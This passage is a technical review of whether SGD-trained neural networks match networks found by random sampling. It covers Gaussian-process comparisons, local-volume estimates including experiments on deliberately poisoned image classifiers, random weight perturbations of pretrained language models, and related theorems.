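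Pakman and colleagues doubled the network's width only once, so their results give little evidence about the effect of size. Doubling it narrowed the gap between random networks and gradient descent on MNIST but widened it on Fashion-MNIST, at all three training-set sizes. A more direct test would keep the 300 images and shrink the hidden layer from 64 units to a few. If random networks then overtook gradient descent, network size would explain much of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. If they stayed behind, the binary weights and the different treatment of training loss would be more likely causes.

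## Do the two methods find the same functions, or only similar accuracy?

SGD and random sampling seem to favour many of the same functions, but not with the same probabilities. With 16 images of 0s and 7s, the probabilities must differ, because SGD's average accuracy is 13.5 points higher than random sampling's. The match is much closer with 10,000 training images, where Mingard and colleagues found that nearly 98% of SGD-trained networks computed a function that also appeared in an estimate of random sampling. However, the estimate assumes infinitely wide networks, and the tests on finite networks are either very small or hard to interpret.

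### Counting functions instead of errors

Two networks can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so Mingard and colleagues compared functions, meaning the full list of labels each network gives on a fixed test set. Their main experiment used MNIST, with even digits as one class and odd digits as the other. It had 10,000 training images and only 100 test images, which still allow 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The test set has to be small because researchers can estimate a function's probability only if it comes up repeatedly. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks needed.

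For each function f, the researchers compared two probabilities. P_B(f|S), written P(f | S) in the volume argument, is the chance that guess and check returns f for the training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the chance that SGD, trained on S from random starting parameters, ends at f.

To estimate P_SGD, they trained a fully connected network a million times, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and counted how often each function appeared. Each run stopped after the first pass through the data that left every training image correctly classified. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 1/√w, where w is the width of the layer, which avoided the oversized starting weights that had put SGD at a disadvantage in Chiang and colleagues' comparison.

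### Estimating random sampling with a Gaussian process

Nobody could fit 10,000 images by guessing, so Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B with a Gaussian process. In an infinitely wide random network, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The covariance between two images depends on the architecture and is high if random networks tend to give them similar outputs. Given training labels y of +1 or −1, the outputs on the test set E are also Gaussian, with

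mean = K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ y
covariance = K_EE − K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ K_SE

K_ES contains the covariances between test and training images, K_SS those among training images, and K_EE those among test images. I is the identity matrix, and σ² is a small allowance for error, which the researchers set to 0.002. Each draw from this distribution gives one output per test image, and the signs of the outputs are the labels. They made a million draws and counted the functions.

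An example with one training image and one test image shows how this leads to generalisation. Suppose both outputs have variance 1 and the training label is +1. If the covariance between the outputs is 0.8, the test output has a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.6, so it is positive 91% of the time. If the covariance is 0.2, the test output is positive 58% of the time. The prediction depends on how similar the architecture makes the two images, even though no weights have been trained.

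Guess and check accepts any output with the right sign, whereas this Gaussian process estimate, with σ² = 0.002, practically requires training outputs within about 0.1 of +1 or −1. Mingard and colleagues chose the small value to imitate the low squared error that SGD reaches. The estimate therefore resembles random sampling at low loss, and comparing it with SGD may miss some of the advantage that SGD gains by reaching low losses.

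They also made a version that requires only the right signs, which they compared with networks trained on cross-entropy, the family of losses that includes the logistic loss. Its probabilities have no exact formula, so they used a further approximation called expectation propagation. This tends to make the probabilities too small, so they multiplied all the values for each task by a constant, which was 3.59 for the main MNIST network but about 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews. For the film reviews, the method can therefore rank functions by probability, but it can't show how probable they are.

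### How closely the functions match

In the main MNIST experiment, both methods found 913 of the same functions. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and their probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten.

The next table covers the tasks where the researchers sampled from both distributions, using squared error as the loss. The LSTM is a network that reads text in order, and Ionosphere is a small dataset with 34 measurements per example. The last two columns give the share of each method's networks whose function the other method also found.

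| Task | Error, trained | Error, Gaussian process | Trained networks matched | Gaussian-process samples matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, fully connected | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels random | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

On a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional network and its Gaussian process agreed even more closely. Both gave the same function more than 99% of the time.

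The overlap figures are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on the number of samples. If a method spread its choices evenly over a billion functions, two samples of a million from that method would share only about 0.1% of their functions. The film-review comparison used 2,200 trained networks, so some of its mismatch may come from the small sample. But sampling can't explain the result with random labels, where the trained networks made more than twice as many errors. Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD follows P_B closely only when some functions are vastly more probable than others, and random labels reduce those differences.

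The two methods probably also match less closely when the training set is small. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, the functions found by the Gaussian process accounted for only about 40% of the networks trained with Adagrad, a variant of SGD. This fits Pakman and colleagues' finding that the accuracy gap generally shrinks as the training set grows. A close match at 10,000 images is therefore weak evidence of a close match at 16 images.

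The correlation covers only a small part of P_B's range, which spans hundreds of orders of magnitude, because most functions that fit the training data are far too rare to appear in a million training runs. The researchers also set aside functions that appeared fewer than ten times, so they compared the two probabilities directly only between about 10⁻⁵ and 1. They acknowledge that the match is a conjecture for rarer functions.

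A simpler pattern seems to lie behind much of the agreement. Mingard and colleagues found that networks misclassify different test images almost independently. If p_i is the chance of getting image i wrong, then

P(f) ≈ (product of p_i over the images f gets wrong) × (product of 1 − p_i over the rest)

The 100 values of p_i therefore predict the probabilities of all the common functions. A few images are much harder than the rest, and they are largely the same ones for SGD and the Gaussian process. Any good classifier might struggle with a badly written 4, so some of this agreement could come from the images rather than a shared inductive bias.

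The paper also compares SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which models gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. The kernel's error on the same task was 1.69%, between those of the Gaussian process and SGD, but its functions included those found by only 65.8% of the SGD-trained networks, compared with 97.7% for the Gaussian process. Similar accuracy on the same images is therefore not enough to produce a match as close as the one between SGD and the Gaussian process. It is striking that a model of random sampling predicted SGD's functions better than a model of gradient descent did.

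### What agreement on a logarithmic scale can hide

The researchers call the match with P_B a first-order effect and the remaining differences second-order, but those differences can be large in accuracy. With cross-entropy loss, Adam had an error of 1.13% with batches of 32 images, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate with batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%. With batches of 128, RMSprop's error was 1.02% and Adagrad's was 2.63%. P_B was the same in all these cases, so it can't explain why some settings led to more than twice as many errors as others.

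Larger batches made Adam perform worse with cross-entropy but better with squared error, where training concentrated more heavily on a few functions that were already probable. Training for 64 more passes after the network fitted the data reduced Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought its function probabilities closer to P_B.

These differences look small on a plot whose axes cover many orders of magnitude. In an invented example, suppose that guess and check gets each test image wrong independently with probability 17.2%, its average error on the 0s and 7s. Suppose also that SGD's probability for each function is proportional to the square of guess and check's. On logarithmic axes, the points would lie on a perfectly straight line. But SGD's error would be

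0.172² / (0.172² + 0.828²) ≈ 4.1%

which is less than a quarter of guess and check's. The example doesn't establish that SGD works this way, but it does show that a perfect correlation is compatible with a gap as large as the one Peleg and Hein measured.

Mingard and colleagues say their results concern why networks with more parameters than data generalise at all, which they treat as separate from how to improve a network that already generalises. Their case on the first question is strong. More than half of all possible functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, while fewer than one in 10²⁴ get at most three wrong. A bias towards functions that generalise has to be strong enough to overcome those odds, and an optimiser that doubles or halves the error rate adds little to it. But that is no reason to ignore the optimiser when predicting how accurate a network will be.

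In the comments on a forum post about this work, *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, Mingard compares tuning the optimiser to changing the temperature of a probability distribution. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution, making probable outcomes even more probable, as squaring does in the example above. Mingard therefore considers the improvement "still fundamentally due to the architecture". This is reasonable in that the architecture determines which functions become more probable. But guess and check does not sharpen the distribution, so the sharpening itself is optimiser bias under the definitions used for the comparison.

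There is some theoretical support for the idea of a changed temperature. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach. In a region where the diffusion rate D is roughly constant, the density of networks at parameters w settles to

p(w) ∝ e^(−γL(w)/D)

where L is the training loss and γ a constant. The Bayesian posterior has a similar form but a different factor in front of the loss, so SGD can concentrate more heavily in some areas. The result describes parameters, not functions, and assumes large batches and long training.

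*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* goes further and calls it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the Bayesian posterior. Even SGD with noise added to make it sample from this posterior would take unrealistically long to do so. Ordinary SGD has the same problem, and it also samples from the wrong distribution on small scales.

### Infinite width and learned features

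Another objection is that infinitely wide random networks don't learn features, which are patterns that the earlier layers detect, such as a wheel or a loop in a digit. In a Gaussian process, fitting the training data changes only how the last layer combines a fixed set of random features. Networks trained with SGD can develop units that respond to specific things, such as cars. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* argued that a Gaussian process would have to imitate a car detector with a huge combination of random features, which would probably generalise worse. The commenter therefore expected the match with SGD to fail on harder tasks.

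Mingard replied that the Gaussian process is only a tool for measuring the volume of functions near SGD's starting point, so its lack of features shouldn't matter. Mingard also argued that features don't improve inductive bias. According to Mingard, if one freezes random early layers, discards any that make a fit impossible, and samples only the last layer, one gets the same functions, with the same probabilities, as by sampling the whole network. If so, features matter mainly because they let a narrow network express functions that would otherwise need a very wide one.

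This argument has a gap for finite networks. Suppose the early layers have two equally common settings, A and B. With A, one in ten random last layers fits the training data, and with B, one in a thousand does. If we draw the early layers once and then redraw only the last layer until the network fits, we get A and B equally often. Guess and check redraws every layer after each failure, so it returns A 99% of the time. It therefore favours early layers that make the data easy to fit, which is a simple kind of feature learning. In the infinite-width limit, the early layers all become equivalent and the difference between the two procedures disappears.

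*Beyond NNGP* (2026) derives a similar effect mathematically by studying unusually large deviations in the outputs of wide Bayesian networks, which the Gaussian limit leaves out. In this setting, the training labels change which similarities between images are most probable. Random sampling in finite networks may therefore find features that the Gaussian process misses, though not necessarily the ones SGD learns. *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to this area, describes feature learning as central to why real networks outperform their Gaussian-process limits and need fewer examples.

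The objection therefore weakens the evidence that the two methods find the same functions, but it doesn't show that they find different ones. A Gaussian process might differ from finite random networks in one way and from SGD in another. In the forum discussion, Mingard called the claim about features a conjecture and said that settling it would require rigorously comparing SGD with random sampling in finite-width networks.

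### Comparisons in finite networks

Mingard and colleagues had made such a comparison, but only for the tiny network with seven binary inputs from Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiments. They used guess and check directly, without a Gaussian process, by drawing 10 billion sets of parameters and keeping those that fitted 32 of the 128 possible inputs. They then compared the resulting functions with those found by SGD. The probabilities of finding particular functions were similar in size for the two methods, but SGD with cross-entropy loss was about twice as likely as guess and check to find the most common function.

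A factor of two is small when frequencies span many orders of magnitude, but it can greatly affect accuracy. If the most common function makes no errors and the others average 20% error, raising its share from 30% to 60% cuts the overall error from 14% to 8%. The researchers also chose target functions that random networks produce fairly often, because guessing would otherwise have found too few fits. The test therefore covers only tasks that suit the architecture.

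In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened the architecture's preference for simple functions. They used ten-layer networks with a tanh activation, which squashes each unit's output to between −1 and 1, and increased the spread of the random weights from 1 to 8. SGD then found more complex functions and generalised much worse on simple targets. The SGD results roughly followed a prediction based on random sampling, which suggests that SGD can't make up for a poor architectural bias.

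Another possible explanation is that the experiment weakened SGD's own bias as well, because SGD also started from the larger weights. Large weights push tanh units towards their limits, where gradients are small, and Peleg and Hein had shown that large starting weights can suppress SGD's bias. Sampling with large weights but training from small ones would help to separate the two effects.

For realistic networks, the closest available comparison uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the parameters as the position of a particle and simulates it sliding across the loss landscape with repeated random pushes. If HMC runs for long enough, it visits networks in proportion to their Bayesian posterior probability. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a 20-layer ResNet and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, using 512 specialised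 processors. The run produced 720 networks and used as much computation as more than 60 million passes of ordinary SGD.

The researchers averaged these networks' predictions and measured how often other methods predicted the same class. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

| Compared with HMC | Test accuracy | Same answer, normal images | Same answer, corrupted images |
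|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Average of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| HMC (one run against two others) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 86.0% |

The average of 50 SGD networks is a fairer comparison with HMC than a single network, because averaging removes errors that any one network would make. This average agreed with HMC on 91.5% of normal images, while HMC runs agreed with each other on 94.0%. If the mistakes had been unrelated, the average and HMC would have agreed on only about 79%. A noisy version of SGD designed to sample from the posterior also agreed with HMC on 91.5%.

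The difference was larger on corrupted images, where the 50 networks had 77.0% accuracy and HMC had 70.9%. Two methods can therefore give nearly the same answers on ordinary test images but generalise differently to unusual ones. Defining a function by its outputs on 100 ordinary MNIST digits would miss this difference.

HMC is an imperfect stand-in for guess and check because the posterior gives more weight to networks with lower loss, instead of treating all fitting networks equally. The HMC runs may also have been too short. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the published runs and found that their predictions agreed on 90% of normal test images but on less than 60% of images in some other datasets. Izmailov and colleagues had found no evidence of such a problem in the predictions for normal images, although some individual weights clearly differed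 between runs, so similar functions can come from different regions of parameter space.

Comparing whole functions at 16 images would be a more direct test, but the same function would almost never appear twice. At 17% error, 100 equally hard test images would allow roughly 10²⁰ typical functions. Comparing the two methods' error rates on each image would be much easier, and Peleg and Hein's 2,000 networks per method would be enough. If both methods had high error rates on the same images, SGD might mostly be strengthening a preference the architecture already has. If the high error rates were on different images, SGD would be adding a preference of its own.

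## What can be measured in networks too large to guess?

Nobody can find a large network that fits the training data by guessing, but researchers can estimate the volume of the low-loss region around a network that gradient descent has found. By these estimates, networks trained to generalise badly sit in far smaller regions than ordinary ones, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But when training data are scarce, the networks in the largest regions are not the ones that generalise best. The method also measures only one region at a time, whereas guess and check samples from all of them.

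### Measuring the room around one network

The method comes from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. Two of its authors later worked on the guess-and-check experiment. One starts at a trained network, picks a random direction in parameter space and moves in a straight line until the training loss reaches a cutoff, such as 0.1. The distance covered is the radius r in that direction. After repeating this for many directions, one estimates the volume as

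V = ω_n × (average of rⁿ)

where n is the number of parameters and ω_n is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. In two dimensions this is the familiar π times the average of r². Huang and colleagues used 3,000 directions per network. The method needs only evaluations of the loss, so it works for networks with millions of parameters.

In so many dimensions, however, the longest radius determines the estimate. Suppose we measure 500 directions around a LeNet with 43,746 parameters, and the radius is 1 in 499 of them and 1.01 in the last. Since 1.01 to the power 43,746 is about 10¹⁸⁹, the average of rⁿ is about 2 × 10¹⁸⁶. Without that one direction, it would be 1. Scherlis and Belrose found that even in a network with only 4,810 parameters, the estimate was very close to the largest single sample.

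The estimate is also usually much too small. Imagine a region shaped like a stretched ball, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its true volume is the same as that of a ball of radius 10. A random direction has a component along every axis, though, and the short axes stop it early:

1/r² = average of 1/(axis radius)² ≈ 0.5

This gives a radius of about 1.41 in nearly every direction. For LeNet, the estimate would be about 37,000 orders of magnitude too low. Sampling directions that point almost entirely along the long axes would correct it, but they are so rare that a sample of 3,000, or even 3 billion, would almost certainly contain none.

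The estimate is correct on average and can't be negative, so the chance that it is at least 10^m times too high is at most 1 in 10^m. Researchers can therefore treat it as a lower limit.

Another flaw is that the method only reaches points connected to the network by a straight line of low loss, so it misses parts of the low-loss region that lie beyond a bend.

Rescaling the weights also changes the region's volume, even when the network computes the same function. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and biases that feed into a layer and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged. Doing this to LeNet's last hidden layer doubles 10,164 parameters and halves 168. The region stretches along the first group and shrinks along the second, so its volume grows by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁹⁶, or about 3,000 orders of magnitude. A common remedy is to scale each random direction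 to match the size of the weights in each filter or layer.

### Poisoned networks have much less room

Huang and colleagues used the method to compare ordinary networks with poisoned ones. They produced the poisoned networks by minimising

(1 − β) × (average of −log p on training examples) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) on poison examples)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The first part is low when the network is right about the training examples, and the second is low when it is wrong about the poison examples. The number β is the share of poison examples in each batch, and raising it makes the network generalise worse.

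Their first task was the swiss roll, in which a network separates two classes of points that wind around each other in a spiral. They trained a network normally, saved its parameters after every tenth pass through the data, and then ran the poisoned training from each saved point. Every time, they found a nearby network with almost perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53%, where chance is 50%. Normal training passed close to all of these networks and ended at 98.5%.

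The second task was SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, which comes with 531,000 extra images that could be used to poison training. The ordinary and the poisoned network both classified every training image correctly, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the ordinary network and 28.2% for the poisoned one. Good minima had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than bad ones.

A small difference in width can produce a gap of that size. In a network with 269,722 parameters, the size of the one Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a radius 9% longer in every direction is enough. Their plots of the loss around the two kinds of minima show only a moderate difference in width.

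They explain the difference by the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the training examples. A small change in the parameters moves the boundary slightly. An ordinary network's boundary lies well away from the training examples, so they stay correctly classified. A poisoned network's boundary has to twist around the training examples to get them right while getting their neighbours wrong. This leaves many of them in small regions that a slight shift can eliminate.

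If this reasoning is right, training should fail when the correct solution has a narrow margin. Huang and colleagues tested this with two classes of points that a circle could separate. When the gap between the classes was wide, networks consistently found the circle. When the gap was narrow, SGD instead found odd-shaped boundaries that were far from most of the points. The preference for wide-margin solutions therefore helps only if the task has a good solution with a wide margin.

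The poisoning experiments have a weakness as a test of the volume hypothesis. A poisoned network must also fit each poison example, and almost any extra condition leaves less room to change the parameters. Testing whether bad generalisation itself reduces that room also requires adding examples with correct labels, as Fan and colleagues later did.

### Measuring volume under the starting distribution

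A region of parameter space can have infinite ordinary volume. For example, if a pixel is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the loss. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by measuring the probability that weights drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize training land in the region, which can't exceed 1.

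They also replaced the cutoff on training loss with a cutoff on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The region ends where the average divergence from the trained network reaches 0.01, so it contains networks that behave almost exactly like the original, whether or not the original performs well. In terms of the volume argument, this measures a piece of P(f), the volume of one function, whereas a loss cutoff measures a piece of the volume of all functions that fit.

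To reduce the underestimation, Scherlis and Belrose used importance sampling, which means drawing more samples where they matter most and correcting for having done so. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P to get v = Pu, measure the radius along v, and replace rⁿ in the average with

rⁿ / |v|ⁿ

The matrix P stretches some directions and shrinks others but leaves volume unchanged. For the stretched ball above, the ideal P multiplies the long axes by 10 and divides the short ones by 10. Any one direction is then enough to compute the volume exactly.

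In a real network nobody knows the long axes in advance. Scherlis and Belrose estimate them from the Adam optimiser's running record of each parameter's squared gradients. Parameters with small gradients can probably move a long way. Because large overestimates are so unlikely, the version of P that gives the largest volume is the most accurate. The improvement was large enough that taking more samples with the old method would probably not have matched it, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates come to the true values.

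They repeated the poisoning test on a ConvNeXt image network with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network again had the smaller volume, with or without importance sampling. Its volume was smaller even when they measured behaviour only on the clean training images, which both networks had learned. The method can therefore detect a difference in generalisation without any examples that the poisoned network gets wrong.

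For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on new images began to diverge. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison at first slowed learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger volume.

Learning had a similar effect in Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. Its local volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then kept shrinking smoothly. By the end, the estimated chance of hitting the trained model's region with random starting weights was 1 in 10^360,000,000, or nearly 12 factors of ten for every parameter. The researchers interpreted this shrinkage as an increase in the information the network contains. The untrained model had the largest volume, so a large volume does not by itself make a network good. Comparing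 volumes is informative about generalisation only when the networks fit the training data about equally well.

### Better networks can have less room

Fan and colleagues asked what happens when the extra training examples have correct labels. They compared networks trained on only 60 MNIST images with networks trained on all 60,000 training images, including those 60. Both kinds fit the 60 images, so both solve the smaller task. Networks trained on 60 images averaged 67.5% test accuracy, and those trained on 60,000 averaged 97.7%.

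The better networks had less volume. The researchers measured volume using the loss on the 60 images alone, with a cutoff of 0.1 and 500 directions per network. To check that a few unusual directions had not produced the result, they also compared the shortest and average radius, and both were larger for the networks trained on 60 images. The same ordering appeared on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, and at every training-set size they tested on these tasks.

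This result separates two ideas that people often combine. The first is that training tends to end in regions of large volume. The second is that flat minima, where the parameters can change a lot without raising the training loss much, generalise better than sharp ones. Huang and colleagues' poisoned networks were consistent with both. In the 60-image task, a network with 97.7% accuracy exists, but training never finds it and instead finds one with 67.5% accuracy that occupies a larger volume. This supports the first idea, but the flatter network generalises worse, so flatness can't be what makes a network generalise.

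On this account, more data helps because it rules out mediocre solutions that occupy large regions of parameter space, as in the volume argument. The regions of accurate networks also shrink, but more slowly, so they eventually become the largest ones left.

Fan and colleagues found a regular pattern in how quickly the regions shrink. If D is the number of training images, the largest radius around a network trained on those images follows

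r_max ∝ D^α

with a negative exponent α. The pattern held across a thousandfold range of data. The last column below, calculated from the exponents, gives the radius that remains when the training set grows from 0.1% of the data to all of it.

| Dataset and network | α | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Test accuracy, all data | Radius remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 67.5% | 97.7% | 28% |
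| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 70.5% | 99.1% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 19.7% | 52.8% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 23.0% | 75.5% | 20% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 63.9% | 88.2% | 8% |

The fully connected MNIST network has 235,146 parameters, so shrinking the radius to 28% of its original length reduces the volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. Convolutional networks are better suited to images, and their regions shrink less. Fan and colleagues suggest that a well-suited architecture makes the loss on a small sample more like the loss on all possible images, so adding data changes the loss less. But the exponents depend heavily on how they are measured. Lowering the loss cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the first exponent from −0.18 to −0.26.

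Wrong labels shrink the regions faster than correct ones do. Starting from 6,000 MNIST images, Fan and colleagues found that adding about 180 mislabelled images (3% of the training set) noticeably reduced the volume, while adding the same number of correctly labelled images had a smaller effect. So the extra conditions alone don't explain the poisoning results. The comparison also means that looking for sharp minima isn't enough to improve a network, because most of them are bad.

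When Fan and colleagues kept the training set fixed and changed the optimiser, networks in flatter, larger-volume regions still tended to generalise better. Smaller batches led to larger volumes and higher test accuracy. So did sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of gradient descent that seeks flat regions, although its gains in accuracy were modest. Flatness is therefore somewhat useful for comparing networks trained on the same data, but it gives the wrong answer when the amount of data differs.

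A less interesting explanation could account for part of the main result. When a network is trained on only 60 images, every update goes toward increasing its margin on those 60, so its parameters can probably change more before its loss on them reaches the cutoff. A network trained on 60,000 images had to fit all of them. The measured volume may therefore partly reflect what each network was trained on, as well as how likely training was to find it.

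### Tasks where training finds the smaller region

On two of Fan and colleagues' tasks, the swiss roll and addition modulo 97, the trend matched that of the image tasks only for small training sets. With more data, the trained networks sometimes had less volume than networks trained on still larger sets. Neither task showed any sign of a power law.

The differences in volume on these tasks were small, about as large as those between runs with different random seeds. Fan and colleagues also point out that regions of one kind can be common even if each is small. If a million similar networks each have a thousandth of the volume of a single rival, together they have a thousand times its volume. This would reconcile the results with the volume hypothesis, but nobody has counted the regions, so it is only a possible explanation.

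The arithmetic task also shows grokking. When the researchers extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed but test accuracy rose greatly. The volume around the network fell steadily, even during the long stretch when test accuracy was flat, so the network that generalised was sharper than the earlier one that had only memorised the training data.

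Fan and colleagues consider this consistent with the volume hypothesis because training found the larger regions of solutions first. But volume alone doesn't explain why training then left them for smaller regions. A search that picked fitting networks in proportion to their volume would tend to do this only if the smaller regions were far more numerous. Earlier work on grokking by Zhang, Shang and colleagues makes that more plausible, since they found that high-volume networks generalised well on a similar task. They estimated the total volume at each level of accuracy, whereas Fan and colleagues measured the surroundings of single networks. The two studies also used different networks, so their results may differ for other reasons.

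### Random guesses around a pretrained network

Guessing works on large language models if it starts from a pretrained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to every weight of the model and tested whether the changed model did better on a particular task. They tried 500 random changes on each model, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

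On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, none of the changed versions of the smallest model matched or beat the original, compared with 64% for the largest model. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, because the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

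However, a randomly changed model can easily match the original by chance. If a random change flipped a few answers without making the model better or worse on average, about half of the changed models would match or beat the original. The figures of 60% and 64% are not far above that. The trend with size could be partly because small models are easier to damage. But Gan and Isola also found that the share of changes that improved accuracy by a set margin, such as five percentage points, grew with model size, which robustness alone would not explain.

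The finding led to a training method that makes 5,000 randomly changed versions of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on 200 examples, and has them vote on each answer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on Countdown from 10.0% to 58.4%, and on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%. Some of the gain was superficial. In a closer analysis of GSM8K, the original model had solved 19.0% of the test questions but written the answers in the wrong format, and had got 12.3% wrong.

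Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced gains like these without changing the weights. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token, or piece of text. The researchers added a fixed random number to each token's score, selected the best versions, and let them vote as before. They also tried voting among 50 randomly sampled answers from the original model, with no selection. The results below are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

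| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| Random weight changes, best 50 of 5,000 vote | 91.7% | 80.7% | 89.8% |
| Random score changes, best 50 of 1,000 vote | 90.7% | 81.3% | 91.9% |
| 50 ordinary samples vote | 92.1% | 77.7% | 89.4% |

Most of the improvement can therefore come from producing varied answers and voting on them. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were often wrong. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful specialists near the pretrained weights, but the gains from voting are no longer good evidence that they exist.

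Better evidence would come from measuring a region's size separately and checking whether random changes hit it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, did something close to this for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language. For each behaviour, they learned a constant vector that produced it when added to the model's internal activity, then measured how far they could rescale or rotate the vector before half of the effect was gone. Random weight changes produced lasting improvements for none of the behaviours in the narrowest quarter of regions and for 17% of those in the widest. The correlation was moderate (0.43), but it supports the idea that random search finds wide regions more often. On GSM8K, the random search succeeded in 12 of their 18 models.

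All of these guesses start from pretrained weights, whereas guess and check starts from random ones. Gradient descent has therefore done almost all of the training before anyone changes a weight. When Gan and Isola applied the same procedure to models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. The estimate for Pythia 31M gives a rough idea of the difference. If random weights have a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing near a trained model, someone guessing from scratch gains no practical benefit from 64% of the networks there being useful rather than 1%.

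*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) attributes the success of random changes near a trained model to local linearity, meaning that performance changes almost in proportion to small changes in the weights. This makes the improvements less surprising, because about half of all directions then improve performance on any task where the model isn't already at a peak, just as half of Random Greedy Search's small steps lower the loss. Pretraining optimises an average over many kinds of text, so it need not end at the peak for any one task. The paper leaves open why some nearby changes help as much as they do.

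Gan and Isola tested random weight changes in a much smaller network, designed to continue simple curves. Without pretraining, the changes hardly affected its predictions. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, they produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line better than the original network's did. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already so good at them that random changes couldn't improve it. Guessing near trained weights thus seems to work when pretraining has covered many tasks without perfecting the one in question. These results concern pretraining and don't test whether architecture alone would favour good networks.

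### Why one region is not enough

The result of guess and check depends on the combined volume of all the bad networks that fit the training data, even if each region they occupy is small. Local volume measures the size of one region, but not how many similar regions there are.

For this reason, even the gap that Huang and colleagues measured on SVHN is not conclusive. There are 10^10,000 ways to label 10,000 images in ten classes, so the number of bad functions could in principle offset a volume difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude. Density-of-states estimates like those of Pakman and colleagues aim to cover all regions together, but so far they have been made only for much smaller networks.

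The networks in these studies are also a selective sample, because nearly all of them were trained by gradient descent, on clean, poisoned or additional data. The comparisons therefore show which trained networks have larger local volumes, but not how any of them compares with a typical random network that fits the data. Peleg and Hein's experiment suggests that this difference matters, because SGD found much better networks on their tasks than typical guesses. Measuring the local volume around their guessed and trained LeNets would show whether SGD's better networks also have larger volumes.

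Scherlis and Belrose write down what a full account would need. Let A and B be two sets of networks with equally low training loss, one that generalises well and one that doesn't. Then

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = [V(A) / V(B)] × [C(A) / C(B)]

Here V is the total volume of each set under the starting distribution, and C is the average factor by which training concentrates probability there. Guess and check treats all fitting networks alike, so its ratio of C values is 1. For gradient descent, that ratio is the optimiser's bias. Scherlis and Belrose propose a modest version of the volume hypothesis, in which the ratio of V values matters more than the ratio of C values. Local volume measures only part of V and does not measure C.

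They also suggest a way to measure the missing factor. One would estimate the volume of starting points near a given one from which training leads to the same behaviour, rather than the volume of the region around a trained network. That volume is almost exactly the probability that training from there produces the behaviour. Dividing it by the volume of parameter settings that produce the behaviour would show how much the optimiser had added.

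## What has been proved about random fitting networks?

Theorems can bound the total volume of fitting networks that generalise well, which measurements around single networks cannot do. Several theorems show that guess and check generalises with enough data if a much smaller network could have produced the labels. Another shows that on a matrix-recovery problem, guess and check does no better than chance once the network is wide enough, although gradient descent succeeds. These results are compatible because the positive theorems require more data as the network gets wider, while the negative one keeps the amount of data fixed. None of the positive theorems gives a useful guarantee for a training set as small as 16 images.

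### Copies of a small network inside a large one

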